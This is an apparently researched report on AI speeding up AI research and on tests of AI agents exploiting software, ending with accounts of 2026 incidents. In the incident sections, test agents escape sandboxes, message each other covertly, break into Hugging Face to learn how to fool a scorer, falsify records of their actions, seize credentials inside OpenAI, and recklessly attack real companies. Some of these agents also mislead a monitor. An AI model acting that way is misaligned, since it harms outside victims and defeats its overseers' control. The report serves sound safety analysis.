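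In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it was due to AI, and METR thought other factors had played a large role when the speed-up began in late 2025.

METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it soon might. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR examined the shortage of experimental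 compute that Whitfill and Wu worry about.

### Cotra's arithmetic

If AI has doubled the pace of a whole company, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the researchers' speedup. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The calculation has three steps, and each needs an assumption.

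1. **From overall progress to algorithms.** Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and assumes that compute kept growing at its old rate. Suppose a company used to gain one unit of progress a year from compute and one from algorithms. To gain four units instead of two, with compute still providing one, it needs three from algorithms. Algorithms must therefore improve 3 times as fast. If they had provided two units to compute's one, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3, because METR's estimates of the speed-up and of AI's share are uncertain.
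2. **From algorithms to labour.** Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experimental compute. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that progress is proportional to the square root of each. Without extra compute, algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast only if effective labour rises by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. **Ideas get harder to find.** Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the researchers need more labour for each further gain. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times and says that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

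The table starts from values within Cotra's ranges and shows how the answer changes with the inputs. The last column shows the answer if ideas have become a quarter harder to find, so that the same effort yields four-fifths as much progress.

| Inputs | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour needed at first | Labour needed once ideas are a quarter harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress doubles, AI causes all of it, and algorithms had provided two-thirds of earlier progress | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 9.8 times |
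| The same, but algorithms had provided half | 3 times | 9 times | 14 times |
| The same as the first row, but progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80 per cent of the rise | 2.1 times | 4.3 times | 6.8 times |
| The same as the first row, but progress is 1.4 times as fast and AI causes 80 per cent of the rise | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 3.4 times |
| The same as the first row, but labour matters twice as much as experimental compute | 2.5 times | 4 times | 5.5 times |
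| The same as the first row, but labour matters half as much as experimental compute | 2.5 times | 16 times | 31 times |

The tenfold figure could therefore easily be 3 or 30. It depends most on the value of labour relative to compute, which is very uncertain, as Whitfill and Wu's two estimates show. If labour could not replace experimental compute at all, as their second estimate implies, no uplift would have been enough. So if AI did cause most of a doubling, either that estimate is wrong or AI has made each experiment more informative. The second explanation is credible because the best model in the TasteVal results needed less than half as much compute as the experts. If it is correct, Cotra's formula would overstate labour's contribution.

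Cotra defines a tenfold uplift as every researcher getting through ten days of work in one, including the reading, thinking and talking. This is worth more than having ten times as many staff, who would duplicate work and have to coordinate. Cotra notes that the estimate fits surprisingly well with the twelvefold figure from the Slack polls. The match is weak support because the range is wide and the polls measured uplift loosely. It would be stronger if staff had answered Redwood Research's question about having extra hours and no AI.

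The third step also limits what a fixed uplift can do. If AI made researchers ten times as productive and then stopped improving, progress would drift back towards its old rate as ideas became harder to find. AI has to keep adding to research labour just to hold the new pace. The growth in uplift that staff report therefore matters at least as much as its level. It matters even more if the twelvefold figure is roughly right, because Cunningham and colleagues based their figure of 9 per cent per index point on only a fourfold uplift. Cotra extrapolates the acceleration to superintelligence within a year, which requires the uplift to keep growing rapidly.

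### The risk reports and Anthropic's threshold

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the report's claims about automated research and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too small a sample and answer options that were too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but it was reassured by its own tests and by the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

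Much of the February evidence was also private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists Anthropic's internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration, alongside the survey.

By August, the best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum to show further improvement, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still called the risk low, but with less confidence. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company told the public AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

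The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall figure above 2 seemed plausible. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible description of the estimate, but readers could reasonably have taken it to mean that the company was well short of doubling. METR agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's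 early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's safety rulebook, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic will have reached it when two conditions hold:

- The company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to more compute or other inputs.

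In the filing for its share sale in early November, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has.

Cotra's reading is reasonable given METR's overall judgement that progress has roughly doubled, mainly because of AI. The index alone gives 1.9, which is slightly below the threshold, but the shortfall is well within the margin of error. A stricter reading would count only the part of the rise that AI caused, which gives about 1.7 on METR's central figures. The baseline is also uncertain, because METR compared recent progress with a nineteen-month average, while the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate, which may have been higher. AI was also contributing somewhat to research by 2025, so an earlier, slower period might be the right comparison. The public evidence shows that Anthropic is close to the threshold, but not whether it has crossed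 it.

### Objections to the doubling

The most serious objection is that outsiders can't check METR's work. Anthropic's redactions cover most of METR's best evidence, including measures of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts of future models. Anthropic had explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that information about compute and training is commercially sensitive, and that it gives evaluators deep access so they can share their conclusions instead. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster.

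METR could disclose where a redaction mattered, and it kept control of its methods and conclusions. This protects readers against a company secretly deleting unwelcome findings, but they still have to take METR's word for much of the evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The redacted evidence could therefore support a doubling without being much clearer than the published evidence.

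METR also disclosed some pressures on its judgement. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. Cotra had warned against this kind of dependence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written six weeks before the assessment came out. The methods for judging these risks are still immature, and Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards from opaque judgements.

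Eryk Salvaggio objects that the benchmarks cover only problems with checkable answers. Companies train models on such problems, so scores can rise without the models improving as much at choosing research questions. METR has a similar reservation, and the failed NeurIPS projects support it. But much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results, so faster progress on checkable tasks can still feed back into the company's work. The objection weakens the claim that the loop will soon run without people much more than the claim that it has sped up.

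Revenue offers a partial check on benchmark tuning, because customers have little reason to pay for a model that is good only at tests. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Todd notes that Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, even if neither company speeds up.

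The assessment also covers only one company. The closest thing to a wider test is the estimate of 1.4 for all developers, which suggests a smaller change but relies on the same index. If AI use caused the speed-up at Anthropic, other companies that use AI as heavily in research should show a similar one. If they don't, something particular to Anthropic, such as an unusually successful model or a slow earlier period, would be a better explanation.

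Finally, Anthropic had a financial interest in the results. METR published its report two weeks before Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading, at a valuation that Salvaggio puts at $1.4 trillion, and a story about AI that speeds up its own development could attract investors. Anthropic invited METR in but did not pay for the work, although Salvaggio describes the report as commissioned by the company. Anthropic's public statements don't show a consistent effort to exaggerate. In August it described the acceleration as smaller than its private figures suggested, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. A company preparing to sell shares may also want to avoid announcing that it has crossed a danger threshold in its own safety policy, so commercial interests could have pushed the published figures in either direction.

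## Tests of AI agents finding and exploiting software flaws

The security part of the claim is easier to test than the self-improvement part. A tester can set up a computer with a security flaw and see whether an agent gets in, whereas testing self-improvement requires estimating how a year of research would have gone without AI.

The simplest tests are puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. The tester hides a short piece of secret text, the flag, in a small system, and the agent has to find a weakness that lets it read the text. Each puzzle tests a single skill. In exploit tests, the agent receives a real, already discovered flaw and has to write a working exploit for it, so these tests don't measure whether the agent can find flaws. The most demanding tests take place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising or measuring attacks and defence. There the agent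 has to plan a whole attack and carry it out over many steps, recovering when something fails.

### Puzzles and time horizons

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023. It sorts its cybersecurity puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them, from under a year for an apprentice to ten years or more for an expert. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models solved just over 10 per cent of the apprentice puzzles in early 2024 and about half of them in 2025. No model could solve an expert puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at expert puzzles, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

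Success rates depend on which puzzles the tester picks, so AISI also calculates a time horizon using METR's method. It timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon grows 2.8-fold a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. A 16-minute horizon would take 32 months to pass four hours at the slower rate and 19 months at the faster one.

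The faster estimate starts in late 2024, when companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering, while the slower one uses data going back to early 2023. The change therefore probably reflects a speed-up that began with the reasoning models, rather than one that happened over the winter. Leaving out any single model keeps the faster estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's separate results on software tasks. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, but AISI could not tell whether their results were a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

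The test no longer has enough hard tasks to settle that question, the same problem METR had with Opus 4.6. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and it solved the sixth once AISI lifted its limit on tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. It keeps the limit low to compare new models with old ones, and because recent models succeed too often without it for AISI to calculate a horizon. The horizons therefore understate what the models can do. The limit probably also makes growth look slower, because recent models gain the most from larger budgets.

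AISI found that recent models that anyone can download perform about as well on security tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. At the faster doubling rate, that gap is roughly one to one and a half doublings.

### From a known flaw to a working exploit

Puzzles are artificial, and a flaw in real software may be impossible to exploit, so researchers have built tests from public records of real flaws. *CyberGym* (2025) covers 1,507 of them. An agent only has to write an input that triggers the flaw, which shows that the flaw exists but does no harm. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent such an input, along with a description of the flaw and the program's source code. The agent succeeds if it uses that flaw to run code it has no permission to run, which it proves by reading a secret it could not otherwise reach.

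ExploitGym contains 898 software flaws, all of which the software's makers had already fixed in current versions. Of these, 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system. Each agent had one two-hour attempt at each flaw. For the main test, Wang and colleagues switched off the software's standard defences and ran the models without the filters that companies put on public versions. GPT-5.5 made no progress with OpenAI's usual filters on.

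| Model | Exploited the intended flaw | Reached the secret by any route | Still succeeded with standard defences on | Average time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 (17%) | 226 | 45 | 55 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 (13%) | 210 | 21 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 (6%) | 65 | 3 | 51 minutes |

No other model managed more than 15. GPT-5.5's attempts cost about $35 each on average, including failures, or roughly $260 for each of its 120 successful exploits.

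The numbers in the second column are larger than those in the first because agents often got in through a different flaw from the one they were given. Usually they came across a more useful one nearby. In rarer cases, an agent decided the given flaw was useless and looked for another. Wang and colleagues did not count these as successes, but an attacker would. Testers still have to check how an agent reached its goal, because AISI has found cheating in all of its own security tests.

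The standard defences stopped most exploits, including 71 per cent of Mythos Preview's and all but three of GPT-5.4's. This is good evidence that older security engineering still works against AI. But the stronger the model, the larger the share of its exploits that got past the defences. Wang and colleagues retested only flaws that a model had already exploited without the defences.

The failures are harder to interpret. An unknown number of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, so the highest possible score could be well below 898. All the models and runs together succeeded on 239. Some agents gave up too soon. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 7 flaws, fewer than the 15 that the older Opus 4.6 exploited, apparently because the newer model often decided early that a flaw was harmless. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. Others ran out of time, as GPT-5.5 did on 36 per cent of the tasks.

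Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the time limit by giving two models six hours per flaw. Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after half an hour, with about 15 exploits. Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after the second hour and never clearly levelled off. The two-hour score is therefore close to the limit of what a weak model can do, while a strong model's score depends partly on how long the test runs.

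Newer models have done better on similar tests. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that ExploitBench also starts from a known vulnerability and requires a complete exploit. It uses different flaws from ExploitGym, so the change from 17 to 100 per cent doesn't measure progress.

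*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes a test in which the model had to find flaws as well as exploit them. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had missed. Its successful runs were also much cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token.

### A 32-step attack

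Breaking into an organisation usually takes more than one exploit. An attacker has to explore the network, get into one machine, move from there to others, and reach something valuable. AISI built a range called The Last Ones to simulate such an attack on a small company. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to steal data from a protected internal database, and the attack has 32 steps in nine stages. AISI's first paper on the range estimated that a person would need 14 hours to complete the attack, and AISI later put it at 20 hours, so both figures are rough.

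With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed an average of 1.7 steps of the attack, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but never finished. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. The later Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a test range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

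The number of completed attacks stayed at zero until April and then jumped, although the average number of steps completed had been rising for over a year. Most of the difference arises because a small improvement on each step greatly raises the chance of completing all 32. If an agent has a 95 per cent chance of getting each step right, and one failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing the attack is 0.95 to the power of 32, or 19 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, the chance is 72 per cent.

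| Chance of success at each step | All 32 steps, no retries | All 32 steps, one retry allowed at each | At least one success in ten separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% | 29% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 88% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

An agent that notices a failed step and tries it again does far better than one that has to start from the beginning. If each attempt at a step has an 80 per cent chance of success, allowing one retry per step raises the chance of completing the chain from less than one in a thousand to more than one in four. Running ten copies from scratch, without retries, gives only a 0.8 per cent chance that at least one will finish. This is probably one reason larger token budgets help so much on ranges, since an agent with tokens left can retry a failed step.

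Running copies in parallel becomes worthwhile once a single attempt has a reasonable chance of success. A model that succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. An attacker needs only one success, so the success rate per attempt can greatly understate how dangerous a model is.

These calculations assume that each failure is independent of the others. If a model fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge, it will fail at the same place on every retry and in every copy. The results on The Last Ones suggest that this happens. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. If all the steps were equally hard, that would imply about 95.3 per cent reliability per step, and the model should have finished about 2 attempts in 10, but it finished none. The same calculation gives between 4 and 5 for Mythos Preview, which finished 3. Ten attempts are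 too few to prove much, but the later steps are probably harder than the earlier ones. The best run by Opus 4.6 completed 22 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole task. Running different models would help more than running copies of the same one if the models got stuck in different places. This happened in ExploitGym, where all the runs together exploited 82 more flaws than the best single model.

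### A range with no planted way in

Both of AISI's earlier ranges had weak defences and a route that the designers had left for the agent to find. Its newest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, followed many standard defensive practices, and did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run.

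GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

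Twelve successes out of twelve are unlikely to be luck, because a run of 12 would happen less than one time in 20 if the true success rate were below 78 per cent. But the result is little help in comparing the model with people, because AISI has not published how long a human team would need. Some news coverage compared the five hours taken to pass the test with the five months taken to build it, but these are different tasks, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

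How the models succeeded may matter more than how fast they did. AISI had given them only a goal. They formed hypotheses about the systems, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. This looks more like research than applying known methods. It is also some evidence that models can do more than well-specified work, although these agents could always tell whether they had got in, unlike agents doing open-ended research.

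AISI set up the range incorrectly, which gave the agents better access to internal systems than it had intended. They still had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. This weakens the result as evidence about attacks from outside. It matters less for whether an AI could exploit weaknesses in its own company's systems, because that AI already starts on the inside.

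### The same skills in defence

A defender who finds a flaw first can repair it. The largest public test of automated repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in the software, and DARPA reported that the systems together found 54 of these and repaired 43. The systems also found 18 real flaws and supplied repairs for 11 of them. A repair took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

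The systems repaired four-fifths of the planted flaws they found, for a price similar to one GPT-5.5 exploit. The comparison is crude because the software and flaws were different and the contest used models a year older than ExploitGym's. But it gives no sign that repairing a flaw is inherently slower or more expensive for AI than exploiting one. The contest ended once a repair passed its checks. In practice, a maintainer also has to accept the repair and users have to install it, which can take much longer.

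AISI reports a similar test on its own systems, in which its staff spent two weeks using several leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its research platform. They found and fixed several real ones. Few published tests come closer to the question of an AI's own security weaknesses, because the platform belongs to an organisation that routinely runs AI models. In another exercise, AISI placed an agent in a sandbox on the same platform and took some precautions to hide the agent's location from it. The agent worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of one of its operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. It didn't break out of the sandbox, but knowing who runs a system is useful for breaking out of it.

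### What the ranges leave out

A range is easier to attack than a real network in some ways. The Zero Energy range is small. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI had to switch off one of the operating system's protections because it did not work well in a simulation, and that the software lacked the latest security updates. The agents also only had to gain control of one part of the network, and did not have to stay there or do any damage.

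Other differences make the range harder to attack than a real company's network. Zero Energy has no forgotten old machines and no real employees who might open a malicious email, so it offers fewer ways in. The agents also had no internet access, so they couldn't look things up as a human attacker could. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts that AISI had tightened its controls after agents in an earlier test acted against real systems. AISI also did not measure how much more the models could do with an expert guiding them. Thesis9 quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling".

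The most important thing missing from these tests is security staff who respond to an attack. Zero Energy ran automatic protection software, which did not stop the agents, but nobody watched or responded to the alerts. On The Last Ones, an agent faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. In a real company, staff might disconnect the machine, cancel the stolen password and make the attacker start again. AISI says it cannot tell from The Last Ones whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and the newer result does not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra could avoid being noticed.

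Defenders would also make retries and parallel copies riskier for an attacker. If each step of a 32-step attack had a 2 per cent chance of setting off an alarm that someone acts on, a single attempt would go unnoticed 52 per cent of the time. Ten parallel attempts on the same network would all go unnoticed less than 0.2 per cent of the time. An attacker facing an alert security team therefore has to choose between trying often and staying undetected, whereas agents on a test range can try as often as their budget allows.

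How much an alarm helps depends on how quickly someone responds. If an alarm had gone off in the first hour on Zero Energy, a team that took two hours to act would have interrupted even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, but a team that took a day would have been too late to stop the median run.

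## Cases in which AI systems broke into real computers during tests

In 2026, AI agents broke into real computers during tests at several AI companies, which provided some actual response times to compare with the calculations. Nobody planned these break-ins, and the companies did much of the investigating themselves. The cases can show that something is possible, but they are weak evidence about how often it happens. In the two best-documented sets of cases, OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that protect their public products to measure what the underlying models could do.

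### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into the servers that run its service. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. They had been working on ExploitGym, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another.

OpenAI began training an experimental model on 7 May, and agents soon found a place inside the company's systems where they could leave one another messages, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). On 26 May they reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in a service that their sandbox was allowed to contact. An OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May, but the people who later handled the security response did not know how much the agents were communicating, according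 to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

On 4 July the agents overloaded and took down the service they were misusing, which led to the first repair. OpenAI deleted the messages and had fixed the flaw by 6 July, but Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents were communicating again two days later by a different route.

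| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the start of training to the first unapproved internet access | 19 days |
| From OpenAI's repair to the agents' return | 2 days |
| From a first foothold at Hugging Face to control of several groups of servers | under 13 hours |
| From entry into Hugging Face's production systems to the end of the agents' access | about 2.5 days |
| From that entry to OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible | 9 days |
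| From the first unapproved internet access to the same discovery | 55 days |

The drop from 19 days to 2 doesn't measure a gain in skill, because these are calendar days rather than hours of work, and the number of agents trying to get out may have changed. OpenAI had also started training a more persistent model on 11 June, and that model could read the earlier agents' messages until OpenAI deleted the messages.

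The 13 hours are close to the 15.4 hours of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, but about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They belonged to a group of 1,200 that had exchanged some 70,000 messages, according to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Most of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recorded failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Because the agents shared what they found, one could continue from where another had got stuck. That makes the group more like a single agent with many retries than hundreds of copies each starting from scratch, and retries help far more in a long attack.

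Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring detected the intrusion, which took place over a weekend. The company would have had to act within half a day to keep the agents from controlling several groups of servers. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

OpenAI took longer to understand its own role in the breach. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke them, but Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them.

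### What limited the harm

Hugging Face's defences blocked 84 operations on its stores of credentials and keys, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and the company found no sign that altered software had reached its users or that anyone had copied its databases in bulk. But the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also had permission to change some of the company's software, so agents trying to cause damage could have done more.

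The agents' behaviour limited the harm too. A Hugging Face employee noticed that whenever an agent issued a potentially destructive command to the company's cloud systems, the agent only simulated the result. OpenAI found that a few agents refused to join the attack, including one that called it "clearly unethical". Others had doubts but went ahead when another agent told them to, so a security team can't rely on this restraint.

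When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack records with AI, safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked much of the work because the records looked like hacking. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model that it ran on its own computers, and says it finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

### What the agents wanted

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked and how to fool it, because they expected it to check how they had got their answers. Early reports said they were looking for the answers to the test, but METR and Redwood Research found that the agents could already produce an answer to any task within hours of making contact with one another. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they got their answers, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

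This account of their motives is good but incomplete. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on events between 7 and 13 July. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), they relied heavily on AI to read the records, and one of the agents they used had taken part in the attack. Cotra, one of the investigators, said they did not think that agent had deceived them but could not confirm that it hadn't.

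The test put pressure on the agents because OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also found that a training run used to develop the main model had sometimes rewarded agents for solving tasks by probing and exploiting the systems around them.

These cases fairly closely resemble Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot, which breaks into other machines to play better chess. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials that might help the group. However, Omohundro expected such behaviour from any sufficiently advanced system with a goal, while OpenAI attributes part of it to faults in training. If OpenAI is right, better training could make it less common.

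### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September. In all four, a model was working on a capture-the-flag challenge built by the same outside company. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to break out of a sandbox. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

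| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
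| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then got into a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

In July, Anthropic said these cases were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. It had changed its mind by September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the run and added stronger hints that the internet was real. The model became more willing to admit that it might be doing harm, but it carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says the models were reckless, meaning that they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm, and that they interpreted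 evidence in whatever way let them continue. The internal model's decision to stop now looks less reassuring, since that model continued the attack in most of the reruns.

Anthropic found no concealment and no cooperation between agents, so its cases are milder in both respects than OpenAI's, where agents ran a large project to falsify the records of their actions. But a model can mislead its overseers without hiding anything. When Anthropic tried one of its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 run, the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated, and the monitor raised no alarm. These are Anthropic's findings about its own models, though it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

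Anthropic took much longer than OpenAI to notice. The Opus 4.6 case happened in January and was discovered in August, and the earliest of the other three happened in April. When Anthropic started looking on 23 July, it found those three by the next day, so the delay came from nobody checking rather than from difficulty in recognising a break-in. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed either.

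### How often this happens

Other companies have had similar cases. Meta said in August that one of its models had hacked a real company's systems during testing. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

Anthropic's first search found six break-ins in 141,006 test runs, or one in about 23,500. At AISI, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs in late July, or about one in 12. The second rate is nearly 2,000 times the first, but neither is a general estimate. Anthropic counted every run in which a model might have had internet access, even if the model had no reason to use it. AISI counted runs of a particular kind of challenge, and included actions that failed. Willison (2026) quotes AISI as saying that all of the attempts were unsuccessful and that it knows of no real harm.

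In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The behaviour is therefore common in at least one situation, though models may rarely end up in it. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because, before doing harm, the newer models always said correctly that they were in a simulation.

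The public record probably leaves out many cases. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an OpenAI employee said related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. California and New York require AI companies to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major companies and wants those companies to log such incidents systematically.

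### The company's own systems

Hugging Face ended the agents' access on 13 July, but they remained active inside OpenAI. By 19 July they had full administrator control of a cluster of research computers and had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. This is direct evidence that agents can exploit weaknesses in their developer's systems. They did so before OpenAI's staff knew that the company's own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

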